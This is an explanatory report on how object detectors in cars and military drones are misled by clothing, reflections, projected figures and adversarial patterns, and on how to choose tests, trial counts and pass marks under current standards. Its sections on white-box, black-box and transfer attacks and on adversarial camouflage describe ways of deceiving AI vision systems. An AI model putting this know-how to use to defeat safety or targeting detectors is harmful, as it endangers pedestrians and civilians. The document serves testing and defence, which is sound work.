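# Camouflage, reflections and optical illusions: how machine vision is misled in safety-critical use, and how to test and defend it

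## How machine vision detects objects and what misleads it

Machine vision is the use of cameras and software to work out what is in a scene. Cars use it to find pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic, and military drones use it to find vehicles and people. Most of these systems use an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class (such as "pedestrian" or "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A car can use these detections to trigger automatic emergency braking for pedestrians (pedestrian AEB), and a weapon can use them to propose a target.

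An object detector can miss a real object or report a phantom, which is an object that isn't there. A car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, and one that detects a phantom may brake hard in front of a lorry. For a weapon, a phantom can be the worse error because it may lead to a strike on something that was never a target. A wrong class counts as both errors, since a detector that labels a bus as a tank has missed the bus and reported a phantom tank.

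### From light to a decision

To capture a frame, the sensor collects light for a short exposure, often a few milliseconds in daylight and longer at night, and turns the amount at each pixel into a number. Information can be lost at this step, before any neural network runs. A dark coat and the dark hedge behind it get nearly the same pixel values if there is too little light. If there is too much, pixels reach their maximum value, and anything brighter than that level looks identical.

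The detector then processes the frame. Many detectors are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small learned filters over the image. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger structures. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a current example from the YOLO family, which they call the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry (they work for the company that makes it). Its five sizes take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics processor, well within the 33 milliseconds between frames of an ordinary video camera. The network makes its predictions at points on a grid, and the paper reports that when earlier versions were trained, an object smaller than the grid spacing could end up with no positive training example. YOLO26 changes the training procedure so that tiny objects,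 which on a road are mostly the distant ones, always get some.

One pedestrian usually produces several candidate boxes, and the software thins them out in two steps. First it discards every box whose score lies below a confidence threshold $\theta$. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), a comparison of image-segmentation models, shows a common way to choose that number: try a range of values on a validation set, and select by the F1 score,

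$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts correct detections, $FP$ phantoms and $FN$ misses. F1 charges the same price for a miss as for a phantom. Whoever sets the threshold for a braking system has good reason to ask whether that is the right price.

The second step removes duplicates, under the name non-maximum suppression. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the same detector, gives the standard rule:

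$$s_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) < N_t \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) \ge N_t \end{cases}$$

Here $M$ is the box with the highest score, $b_i$ is another box with score $s_i$, and $N_t$ is the permitted overlap.

Suppose the network draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall around a pedestrian, with a score of 0.82, and a second box of the same size five pixels to the right, with a score of 0.74. With $\theta = 0.5$, both pass the first step. They share 3,500 pixels and together cover 4,500, so their IoU is 0.78. With $N_t = 0.7$, the rule sets the second score to zero, leaving only the first box. If the pedestrian then puts on a jacket with an unusual print and the scores fall to 0.31 and 0.27, the first step removes both boxes. The network still placed a box correctly around the person, but the rest of the system receives an empty list. A threshold of 0.3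 would have kept the detection, but it would also have let through every false detection that scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

Duplicate removal can itself cause a miss. If two people walk side by side and their boxes overlap too much, the rule deletes one of the boxes. YOLO26 avoids the overlap step. Jocher and colleagues explain that its developers train two output branches, one that may produce many boxes per object and one that must produce a single box, and that the deployed detector can run on the second alone. The score of 0.31 would still have to clear the user's threshold.

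A tracker then links the detector's boxes from frame to frame. A typical tracker opens a track only after a box has appeared in several frames, and keeps it open for a short time if the box disappears. Losing a single frame therefore often has no effect. A car at 50 km/h moves about 0.46 metres between frames at 30 frames per second, so it travels about 4.6 metres over ten lost frames in a row. If the jacket keeps the detector's score low from the start, the tracker never opens a track.

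Many systems then use sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors into one estimate of the scene. They usually pair the camera with radar and sometimes with lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Designers have to decide how the system responds when the sensors' outputs conflict. If any one sensor can trigger braking, the system is more likely to brake for a phantom object. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces that risk but makes the system more likely to miss a real object.

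The last stage is the decision. A car divides the distance to the object by the closing speed to get a time to collision (25 metres at 50 km/h gives 1.8 seconds), and brakes when that time becomes too short and the paths cross. A drone passes its track to a human operator or to software that selects targets. A lost bounding box is a fault in only one stage, so finding out whether the system fails over the complete approach to the pedestrian requires a separate measurement.

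### What the network has learned to use

Developers train a detector by showing it labelled images and adjusting its internal weights to reduce its errors. The detector learns to use any feature that helps predict the label. If most pedestrians in the training images stand upright on a pavement, these features can include the pavement and the vertical folds of trousers. The detector may then miss a person lying in the road under a blanket, because both features are absent.

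*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made this concern famous with an experiment on image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture but draw no boxes. The team used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same pictures. The full study included nine experiments, with 97 people and 48,560 trials in total. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN of the period, and 17.2%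 to 42.9% for the other three CNNs.

The training images were much of the cause. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, raised its shape share to 81%. An object detector's score on a standard benchmark also rose from 70.7 to 75.1 when it was built on a network trained on both the original and repainted photographs and then tuned on the originals.

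Those numbers describe the networks of 2018. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape share of 87% for a very large transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports 52.9% to 73.8% for models that combine vision with language, measured when they answered multiple-choice questions. It would be rash to assume that the 87% also holds for a detector in a car, because such detectors can be far smaller. The smallest model of the YOLO generation before YOLO26 has 2.6 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than that transformer.

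Researchers also dispute what the 2018 test measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting spread texture over the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. They removed one cue at a time instead. With texture smoothed away, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. A modern training recipe raised the network's figure to 62%. This suggests that the older CNNs relied more on small pieces of contour than on texture. By contrast, networks trained on overhead imagery lost a good deal of accuracy without texture. This may matter for drones, although the imagery showed types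 of land, not military vehicles.

A second objection is that the shape share does not measure how often a network recognises shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape share as one which recognises 80% and 20%. When they let CNNs choose from all the ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. A high shape share is therefore weak evidence that a network will still recognise a person's outline when the clothing changes.

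Work from 2026 has not settled whether vision networks rely more on texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks still favour texture on a set of small images in which texture and shape conflict, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that most of the recent transformers it examined can use shape to separate an object from its background, even when textures are randomised. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested whether a preference for shape helps a network recognise pictures that have lost their texture but kept some of their edges. The transformer retained 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than an ordinary CNN did. Testers therefore cannot infer a detector's weaknesses from its architecture and have to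 test the detector itself on unusual surfaces and backgrounds.

### Unfamiliar inputs and optimised patterns

The pedestrian's score could have fallen from 0.82 to 0.31 for either of two reasons. The jacket may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training images. Or its print may be an adversarial pattern, which is a printed, painted or projected pattern computed to make a vision model fail. An adversarial patch is a pattern of this kind confined to a limited area, such as a sticker, while adversarial camouflage covers most of an object, such as a garment or vehicle.

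The general term for an input altered in this way is an adversarial example. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define it by comparing a model $f_1$ with a human observer $f_2$. The altered image $x^*$ is adversarial if

$$f_1(x) \neq f_1(x^*) \quad \text{and} \quad f_2(x) = f_2(x^*),$$

with the two images also close together by a measure of human perception. The model's answer changes and the person's does not. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, write the attacker's task as a search for the change $\delta$ that moves the model's output $F$ furthest while staying within a limit $\epsilon$:

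$$\arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(F(x), F(x + \delta)\big).$$

Early research limited $\delta$ so that people could not see it. A printed jacket is visible, so the relevant limits are the printable area and the colours that ink can reproduce.

Researchers have not settled why such patterns exist. One possible explanation, from the US standards institute NIST (2025), is that models rely on "non-robust" features, which predict the label in the training images but do not correspond to anything people perceive.

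The two causes need different tests. Unfamiliar clothing turns up at some natural rate, so a tester can sample it and estimate how often the system fails. Developers can usually reduce these failures by adding similar images to the training set. An attacker deliberately picks the worst case, so an average over ordinary jackets is nearly useless, and the attacker can search for a new pattern after the system is retrained. To help separate the causes, a tester can print a second jacket with the same colours and contrast but a scrambled pattern. If both jackets hide the wearer equally well, the optimisation contributed nothing.

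An attack can be deliberate without involving any optimisation. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made using cropping, masking and blurring. Wearing black at night to avoid a camera is a similar tactic.

What an optimising attacker can achieve depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the pattern moves the score. A black-box attacker doesn't know the internals, but can query the model repeatedly and observe its outputs. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against classifiers, which is still a lot if each query requires driving a car past a test dummy. A black-box attacker can also rely on transfer, where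 a pattern computed on one model works against a different one. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the result carries over to the target. White-box tests are useful even where no real attacker would have such access, because they approximate the worst case.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the pattern causes the intended failure. For detectors, Guo and colleagues list more specific measures, including the share of objects that disappear and the increase in phantoms. The success rate can vary greatly with the unit of a trial and the baseline. A trial may be a single frame or an encounter, which is one complete approach of the system to an object. The baseline matters because a detector misses some objects even without the pattern. Suppose it finds a person in 90 of 100 frames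 with a plain jacket, but in only 27 of those frames with the patterned one. It now misses the person in 73 frames, but it would have missed 10 of those anyway, so the pattern removed 63 of 90 detections, a rate of 70% per frame.

### Disguise, reflection and illusion

The failures fall into three classes according to what has changed in the scene.

| Class | What changes | Deliberate case | Accidental case |
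|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | The object's own surface | A person wears a print computed to hide them from the detector | A pedestrian in a dark coat crosses in front of a dark hedge |
| Reflection | The path of the light | Someone props a mirror against a vehicle, and the camera records the grass verge | Low sun glances off a wet road and drowns a pedestrian in glare |
| Illusion | A picture or a false cue to depth enters the scene | Someone projects a human figure on to the road | A life-size person in a bus advertisement gets a pedestrian box |

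Published attacks are spread very unevenly across these classes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' table of physical attacks lists eleven methods against person detection with ordinary cameras, of which eight use clothing and three use patches. Projected light appears several times in the table, mostly against image classifiers and traffic-sign recognition, but mirrors are not listed.

Surfaces reflect light in three ways, each of which affects sensors differently. Cloth, concrete and matt paint are rough compared with the wavelength of light, which is about half a thousandth of a millimetre, so they scatter light in all directions. This is called diffuse reflection. A diffuse surface looks about equally bright from every side, and a camera or lidar receives some light back from it from any position. Detectors are trained mostly on surfaces like these.

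Specular reflection is mirror-like: light leaves a smooth surface at the angle at which it arrived. The camera then records whatever lies along the reflected path, and a lidar pulse may return late or not at all. Glass and water do this only in part. Light that meets a surface head-on reflects in the proportion

$$R = \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the refractive index of the material. For glass, with $n = 1.5$, this gives 4% at each face. The share climbs towards 100% as the light comes in at a shallower angle, which is why a shop window that is transparent from the front looks like a mirror from along the pavement, and why a wet road shines towards a low sun.

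Retroreflective strips on safety clothing send light back towards its source. One common design uses tiny corners made of three mirrors at right angles. Each mirror reverses one component of the light's direction, so a ray travelling along $(x, y, z)$ leaves along $(-x, -y, -z)$, whatever its angle of arrival. Other strips use glass beads to similar effect. The returned light stays within a narrow cone around the lamp, so a camera close to the headlights records the strips as very bright, possibly at the maximum pixel value, while the coat around them stays almost black. When the light comes from a street lamp far from the camera, the same strips can look like dull grey tape.

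## Choosing the hazards to test and the pass mark

A test team can't test a car against every coat, wet road and bus advertisement, so it has to choose which hazards to include. It should also decide what result will count as a pass before the first run. Accidental hazards and attacks need different methods, because a team can count how often pedestrians wear dark coats but not how often someone will try to fool its car next year.

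### Accidental hazards

For accidents, the car industry usually takes its method from ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a car might drive into a pedestrian in a dark coat even though its camera is working and meets its specification, because the design wasn't good enough for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a severed camera cable.

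ISO 21448 describes such a failure as a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, exposed by a triggering condition, which is something in the scene that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. For example, a detector may be weak at recognising people in reflective strips because its training images contained few of them. The weakness does no harm until a runner in a striped jacket crosses an unlit road and the car doesn't brake. The runner crossing is the triggering condition. Separating the two terms helps because one insufficiency can have many triggers. A team that only adds striped jackets to its training images may leave the detector just as weak on cyclists with reflective panniers.

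The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. Known hazardous scenarios can go straight on to the test list. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder, as nobody can write a test for a case they haven't thought of. The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Describe the function and the conditions in which it should work.
2. List the dangerous behaviours of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake or braking for nothing, and judge how severe the harm would be and whether the driver could still prevent it.
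3. Look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce each behaviour.
4. Change the design where the risk is too high.
5. Test the known hazardous scenarios one by one.
6. Search for unknown ones, for example with long drives on public roads and random variation in simulation.
7. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release.

If a test car fails to slow down for two workers carrying a mirror across the street, the team has found a previously unknown hazard and adds a test for it. ISO 21448 gives no universal figure for acceptable risk, so each team has to set a target and justify it.

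### Deliberate hazards

ISO 21448 leaves attacks to the field of cybersecurity, where a team starts by writing a threat model, which describes the attacker the system should withstand. The threat model covers the attacker's goal (hiding themselves, hiding something else or creating a phantom), their knowledge of the vision model, from white-box to black-box, and their access to the scene. Almost anyone can change their own jacket, but repainting a stranger's van requires about an hour undisturbed with it. Some attackers don't have to touch the scene. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list an attack on vehicle detection that uses sound, which can disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture.

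The threat model should also include the money and practice runs an attack takes, and how much attention the attacker can tolerate. A soldier painting a tank doesn't care if the paint looks odd to people nearby, but someone who alters a road sign in a town needs passers-by to ignore it. The vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, offers a way to turn such details into a feasibility rating, by scoring the time the attack takes, the expertise, product knowledge and equipment it needs, and the window of opportunity.

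### Why the two kinds need different rankings

Accidental hazards have a natural frequency, so a team can rank them by exposure, meaning how often the system meets the condition, and by the severity of the result. Some of the evidence comes from crash records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare crash rates for the same vehicle models with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking (*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, 2022). Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall. The odds of a crash fell by 32% in daylight, but there was no difference on roads without street lighting at night, when three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen.

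The lighting results came from fewer than 650 crashes involving cars of model years 2017 to 2020, so they are weak evidence of how today's systems perform. They are better evidence of exposure. Night-time performance still seems to be a problem. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026) that preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles showed difficulty in consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

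Deliberate attacks have no stable rate that a team can estimate from past records. If nobody wore an adversarial jacket last year, the recorded rate is zero, but it could jump within days of someone posting a printable file. A team therefore does better to consider how hard the attack is and whether anyone would gain from it. Few pedestrians have a reason to hide from a car's detector, because the car might hit them, but a tank crew has a strong reason to hide from a drone.

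### Two worked hazard tables

The table below is for a car with pedestrian AEB that has to work at night. The frequencies and effort ratings are illustrative judgements, which a real team would replace with its own data.

| Cause | Error | Consequence | How often or how easily | Test chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat on an unlit road | Miss | The car hits the pedestrian at or near full speed | Very often | Repeated encounters with a dummy in ordinary dark clothes, on low and high beams |
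| Reflective strips | Miss | Same | Often, among runners and road workers | The same encounters, changing only the strips |
| Glare from oncoming headlamps on a wet road | Miss | Same | Most wet nights | Encounters on a wet track with a lamp facing the car |
| Life-size person on a lit poster | Phantom | Hard braking, and perhaps a collision from behind | Daily on city routes | Drives past posters, counting brake activations per kilometre |
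| Jacket with an adversarial pattern | Miss | The car hits the wearer | Cheap to print, but the wearer has little to gain | White-box search for a pattern, then encounters with the printed jacket |
| Human figure projected on to the road | Phantom | Hard braking | Needs a projector and a place to stand, and the attacker can leave quickly | Night encounters with projected figures of varied size and brightness |

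The first two rows should take most of the track time because exposure is high, a miss can kill, and there is already direct evidence of failure. Carrier Management (2025) reported that in insurers' tests with different clothing, two of three cars hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs. Failures in glare are also on record, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 into Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

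Phantoms can happen without an attacker, and they are easy to underrate because most end without a crash. The trucking magazine Land Line (2026) describes an open NHTSA investigation, begun in 2023, into false braking on certain Freightliner trucks. It started from 18 complaints, and in some cases the truck stopped completely in a traffic lane. Drivers had separately told regulators that a guardrail on a bend or the shadow of an overpass had set off false braking.

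For a drone that proposes targets to a human operator, the order changes.

| Cause | Error | Consequence | How often or how easily | Test chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, dust or foliage unlike the training images | Miss | The operator never sees the target | Often, by season and region | Flights over the same vehicles in different seasons |
| Farm machine or lorry that resembles a launcher | Phantom | The operator may approve a strike on civilians | Often, where people live and work near the fighting | Flights over civilian traffic, counting false proposals per hour |
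| Sun glinting off water or greenhouse roofs | Miss or phantom | A hidden target, or a wasted search | Daily in clear weather | Flights at varied sun angles |
| Camouflage net or heat-masking cover | Miss | The target survives | Easy, with a strong motive | An opposing team hides vehicles as it likes |
| Inflatable or wooden decoy | Phantom | A wasted weapon, or a revealed position | Easy, with a strong motive | Decoys mixed with real vehicles |
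| Adversarial pattern on the attacker's own vehicle | Miss | The target survives | Moderate, and easier after the capture of a drone | White-box search, then flights over painted panels |
| Adversarial pattern that makes a civilian vehicle resemble a target | Phantom | The operator may approve a strike on civilians | Harder, since it needs access to someone else's vehicle | White-box search aimed at that one error, with operators in the loop |

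Deliberate hazards rank higher on this list because the opponent has a motive, time and control over its own equipment. A captured drone may also give the opponent a copy of the model, so a white-box test is realistic. Switching to a thermal camera doesn't remove the threat. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list five physical attacks on infrared person detection, four of which use clothing.

The hazard in the last row is unlikely but belongs in the table. A team that multiplied likelihood by severity might drop it, which would be a mistake if the likelihood was a guess about an enemy's intentions.

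### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a car completes three night-time encounters with a dummy and stops every time. To see how little that proves, let $p$ be the true failure rate per encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ for which a clean result would still have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \ \text{ for large } n.$$

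The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. After three clean encounters the bound is 63%, so a car that hits the dummy in more than half of encounters could still have produced that result. After 60 the bound is about 5%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The team needs 299 clean encounters to claim "less than 1%". If one encounter ends in a collision, the team needs 473 in total to make the same claim.

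How the team uses the bound depends on exposure. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 critical encounters a year with pedestrians on unlit roads, and 50 of those pedestrians wear reflective strips. After three clean runs with a striped dummy, the bound allows an average of about 32 collisions a year among the 50. After 60 clean runs, it allows between two and three. To allow no more than one, the bound has to fall to 2%, which takes 149 clean runs.

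These calculations are easy to get wrong. A four-second approach at 30 frames per second gives 120 frames but counts as only one encounter, because the frames are not independent trials. Pooling conditions can also hide weak spots. If a team spreads 60 encounters evenly over 12 combinations of clothing and lighting and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% for the mixture but 45% for any single combination, which has only five encounters. A team that reruns a failed encounter because the dummy was crooked can no longer count the series as failure-free, unless it wrote the rule for discarding runs beforehand.

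For phantoms, the natural measure is the rate of false braking per kilometre. If a car drives $d$ kilometres without braking falsely, the upper bound on that rate is about $3/d$, so a claim of less than one false braking event per 100,000 km needs 300,000 km without any. Simulation makes such distances practical, but the bound then applies to the simulated car in the simulated world.

None of this carries over to an attacker. The bound limits an average over the encounters from which the team sampled. Write $f(x)$ for the chance that the system fails when it meets jacket $x$, and $D$ for the jackets people ordinarily wear. Then

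$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)] \le 0.001 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_x f(x) = 1$$

can both be true. The team may run 3,000 clean encounters with jackets from ordinary shops, and an attacker may still own one print that works every time. More shop jackets won't help, because the chance of drawing that print at random is practically zero.

Repeated trials of a particular pattern still show how reliably it works, but they don't limit how well the next pattern could work. Evidence that a system can resist an attacker therefore has to include how the testers searched for patterns: how much they knew about the model, how many patterns they tried, how long they optimised them, and whether they adapted to the defence. Even a low success rate may not be reassuring. A pattern that works in 5% of encounters is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 tries, and someone with a projector beside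 a busy road gets 14 tries in minutes.

### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main official texts differ widely in whom they bind and in which of these hazards they name.

| Text | Who must follow it | Adversarial patterns | Reflections | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Makers of new cars and light trucks, from September 2029 | No | No | No, apart from a fixed specification for the mannequin |
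| IIHS ratings, as described in 2022 | Nobody, though makers want the awards | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, with limits for cars and an exclusion for military use | Yes, as "adversarial examples" | No | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (US) | The US military | No, only countermeasures in general | No | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 (US) | Nobody | Yes, including stickers on road signs | No | Only printed spectacle frames |

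FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, requires a car to warn the driver, brake by itself and not touch the pedestrian mannequin (*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, eCFR). The tester may pick any speed within a range, which makes it harder to tune a car to one test. At night, with no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light, the ranges start at 10 km/h and go up to 60 km/h for an adult crossing from the right, 55 km/h for one standing still and 65 km/h for one walking along the road. The tests use low and high beams separately. Only the daylight tests include a child mannequin.

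The test conditions exclude many of the hazards this report covers. Testers don't drive towards or away from a low sun. The road is dry, no rain falls, and apart from required props, nothing stands within 7.4 metres of the car's path, so no shop windows or posters are that close. A separate regulation specifies the mannequin's appearance. Its list of references, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Matter incorporated by reference*, includes an ISO standard for pedestrian targets and one for comparing paint colours.

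Two tests, both in daylight at 80 km/h, check whether the car brakes for phantom obstacles. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked vehicles. It fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's braking. The steel plate is a sensible test for radar because it reflects radar strongly, but neither test includes a picture of a person to test the camera.

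Carmakers objected to the pass mark. They wanted to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. They pointed out that brake timing varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's tests of three vehicles, which is 2.5 metres at 60 km/h. They also argued that even the best vehicle in the tests with a car ahead had failed some runs under the hardest condition. The agency refused both requests in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024). It replied that one vehicle it had tested could already meet the requirements and was priced below the market average.

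The arithmetic supports the agency on repeated runs. A car that hits the mannequin in one encounter out of five would pass a five-out-of-seven test 85% of the time. It would also pass a single run 80% of the time, so "no contact" is a strict pass mark only if testers repeat the run many times. The standard specifies neither a required number of runs nor a maximum.

FMVSS 127 still requires compliance from 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, and NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. A court challenge by the carmakers has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

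Consumer ratings can change what carmakers offer faster than law can. After IIHS made a good pedestrian AEB score a condition of its safety awards in 2019, the share of tested vehicles offering the system rose from three in five to nearly nine in ten within two years. Those scores came from daylight tests. When IIHS repeated the tests in the dark with eight small SUVs, seven generally did worse. The eighth, which used only radar, did about as well as before, but it had been the worst of the group in daylight. IIHS then planned separate night-time ratings. A daylight rating from that period is therefore no evidence about the first row of the car table.

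Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise in their environment, which could cover a confusing reflection. Where appropriate, they also need measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. The article doesn't specify a test or an acceptable failure rate. It doesn't apply directly to cars, which stay under the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Act only obliges the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes later rules under those laws. The Act doesn't cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

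US military drones come under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its January 2023 text covers both weapons that select targets themselves and those that only propose them to an operator. It requires realistic testing to show that the weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who use "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Nets, decoys and computed patterns all qualify. The directive leaves testers to decide which ones to try and how many failures to accept.

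The voluntary NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, has the most specific vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so a team can use it as a checklist for a threat model. It does not prescribe trials or a pass mark.

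## Testing pedestrian detection with ordinary clothing and night lighting

Ordinary dark clothes can make a pedestrian hard for a car to detect at night, and with some cars, so can clothes designed to make the wearer visible. The best-known evidence comes from track tests that Kidd and Spivey ran for IIHS, the insurers' research body, and reported in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025).

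### The insurers' clothing test

They drove three 2023 model-year small SUVs (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester) at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. The mannequin entered from the near side of the road in half the conditions and from the far side in the rest. It wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a highly reflective running jacket, or black with 3 cm retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints. Street lighting at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20. Testing every combination with low beams gave 24 conditions per car, and two more used high beams with black clothes and no street lighting.

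The team tested each condition in up to three trials of one encounter each, and stopped early when two trials in a row gave a clear result, either almost no slowing or almost a full stop. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of its 59, and the Subaru in one of its 53 (2%).

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much speed the cars lost on average before impact. 100% means the car always stopped in time.

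| Outfit (low beams) | Honda, unlit | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| All white | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With high beams on, no street lighting and the pedestrian dressed in black, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%. The Subaru slowed by 100% in every condition except with the strips at 10 lux, where it slowed by 82%.

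Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for black clothes with reflective strips at the joints. The researchers put the strips there because human drivers quickly recognise a walker from bright points moving at the joints. The Mazda gives the clearer comparison, because it slowed by 30% to 84% for the same clothes without strips. The Honda didn't slow for plain black clothes on an unlit road either, so the strips couldn't have reduced its braking on that road.

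Kidd and Spivey conjecture that the systems may have treated the bright strips on black cloth as separate shapes, not as one human figure. The Mazda's response to the jacket fits this, because the jacket reflects at least as strongly but keeps the torso in one piece. However, the Honda didn't respond to the jacket either, so brightness itself may also matter, for example if strong reflections lower the camera's exposure and darken the rest of the body. Testing two more outfits would help separate these explanations. One would have matt white tape instead of the strips, which keeps the broken outline but removes the retroreflection. The other would have the same reflective strips in positions that don't follow the limbs.

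The study covers only three cars, with about two trials in most conditions, and the researchers ran no inferential statistics. Some of the differences could easily be due to chance, such as the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothes when the lighting increased. The averages also combine both crossing directions, so a figure like 39% may mix full stops with no response. The researchers chose the mix of outfits and lighting, so the 84% and 88% are not estimates of how often these cars hit real pedestrians. The complete absence of braking for the strips, at three light levels and from both sides, is much harder to attribute to chance.

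The Subaru, a production car of the same size and year as the other two, could stop for all four outfits, so the failures weren't an unavoidable limit of the technology. It isn't clear why the Subaru did better. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, but Kidd and Spivey don't specify which two. Three years earlier, IIHS had tested a 2019 Forester in the dark. That model used only cameras and did about as well as three cars with both sensors, including a 2020 CR-V. If the 2023 model also lacked radar, radar can't explain its success. Better cameras, headlights or training images might explain it, as might a lower confidence threshold. A low threshold would also produce more phantom detections, which the study didn't measure.

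### Fluorescent workwear

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent cloth rather than black, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether such clothing would cause the same failure. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested it later that year. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) compared the mannequin's standard clothes with a fluorescent shirt and trousers of the highest US visibility class, again at 40 km/h. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. Each car had five runs per condition.

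| Car | Night, standard clothes: collisions avoided | Night, workwear: collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

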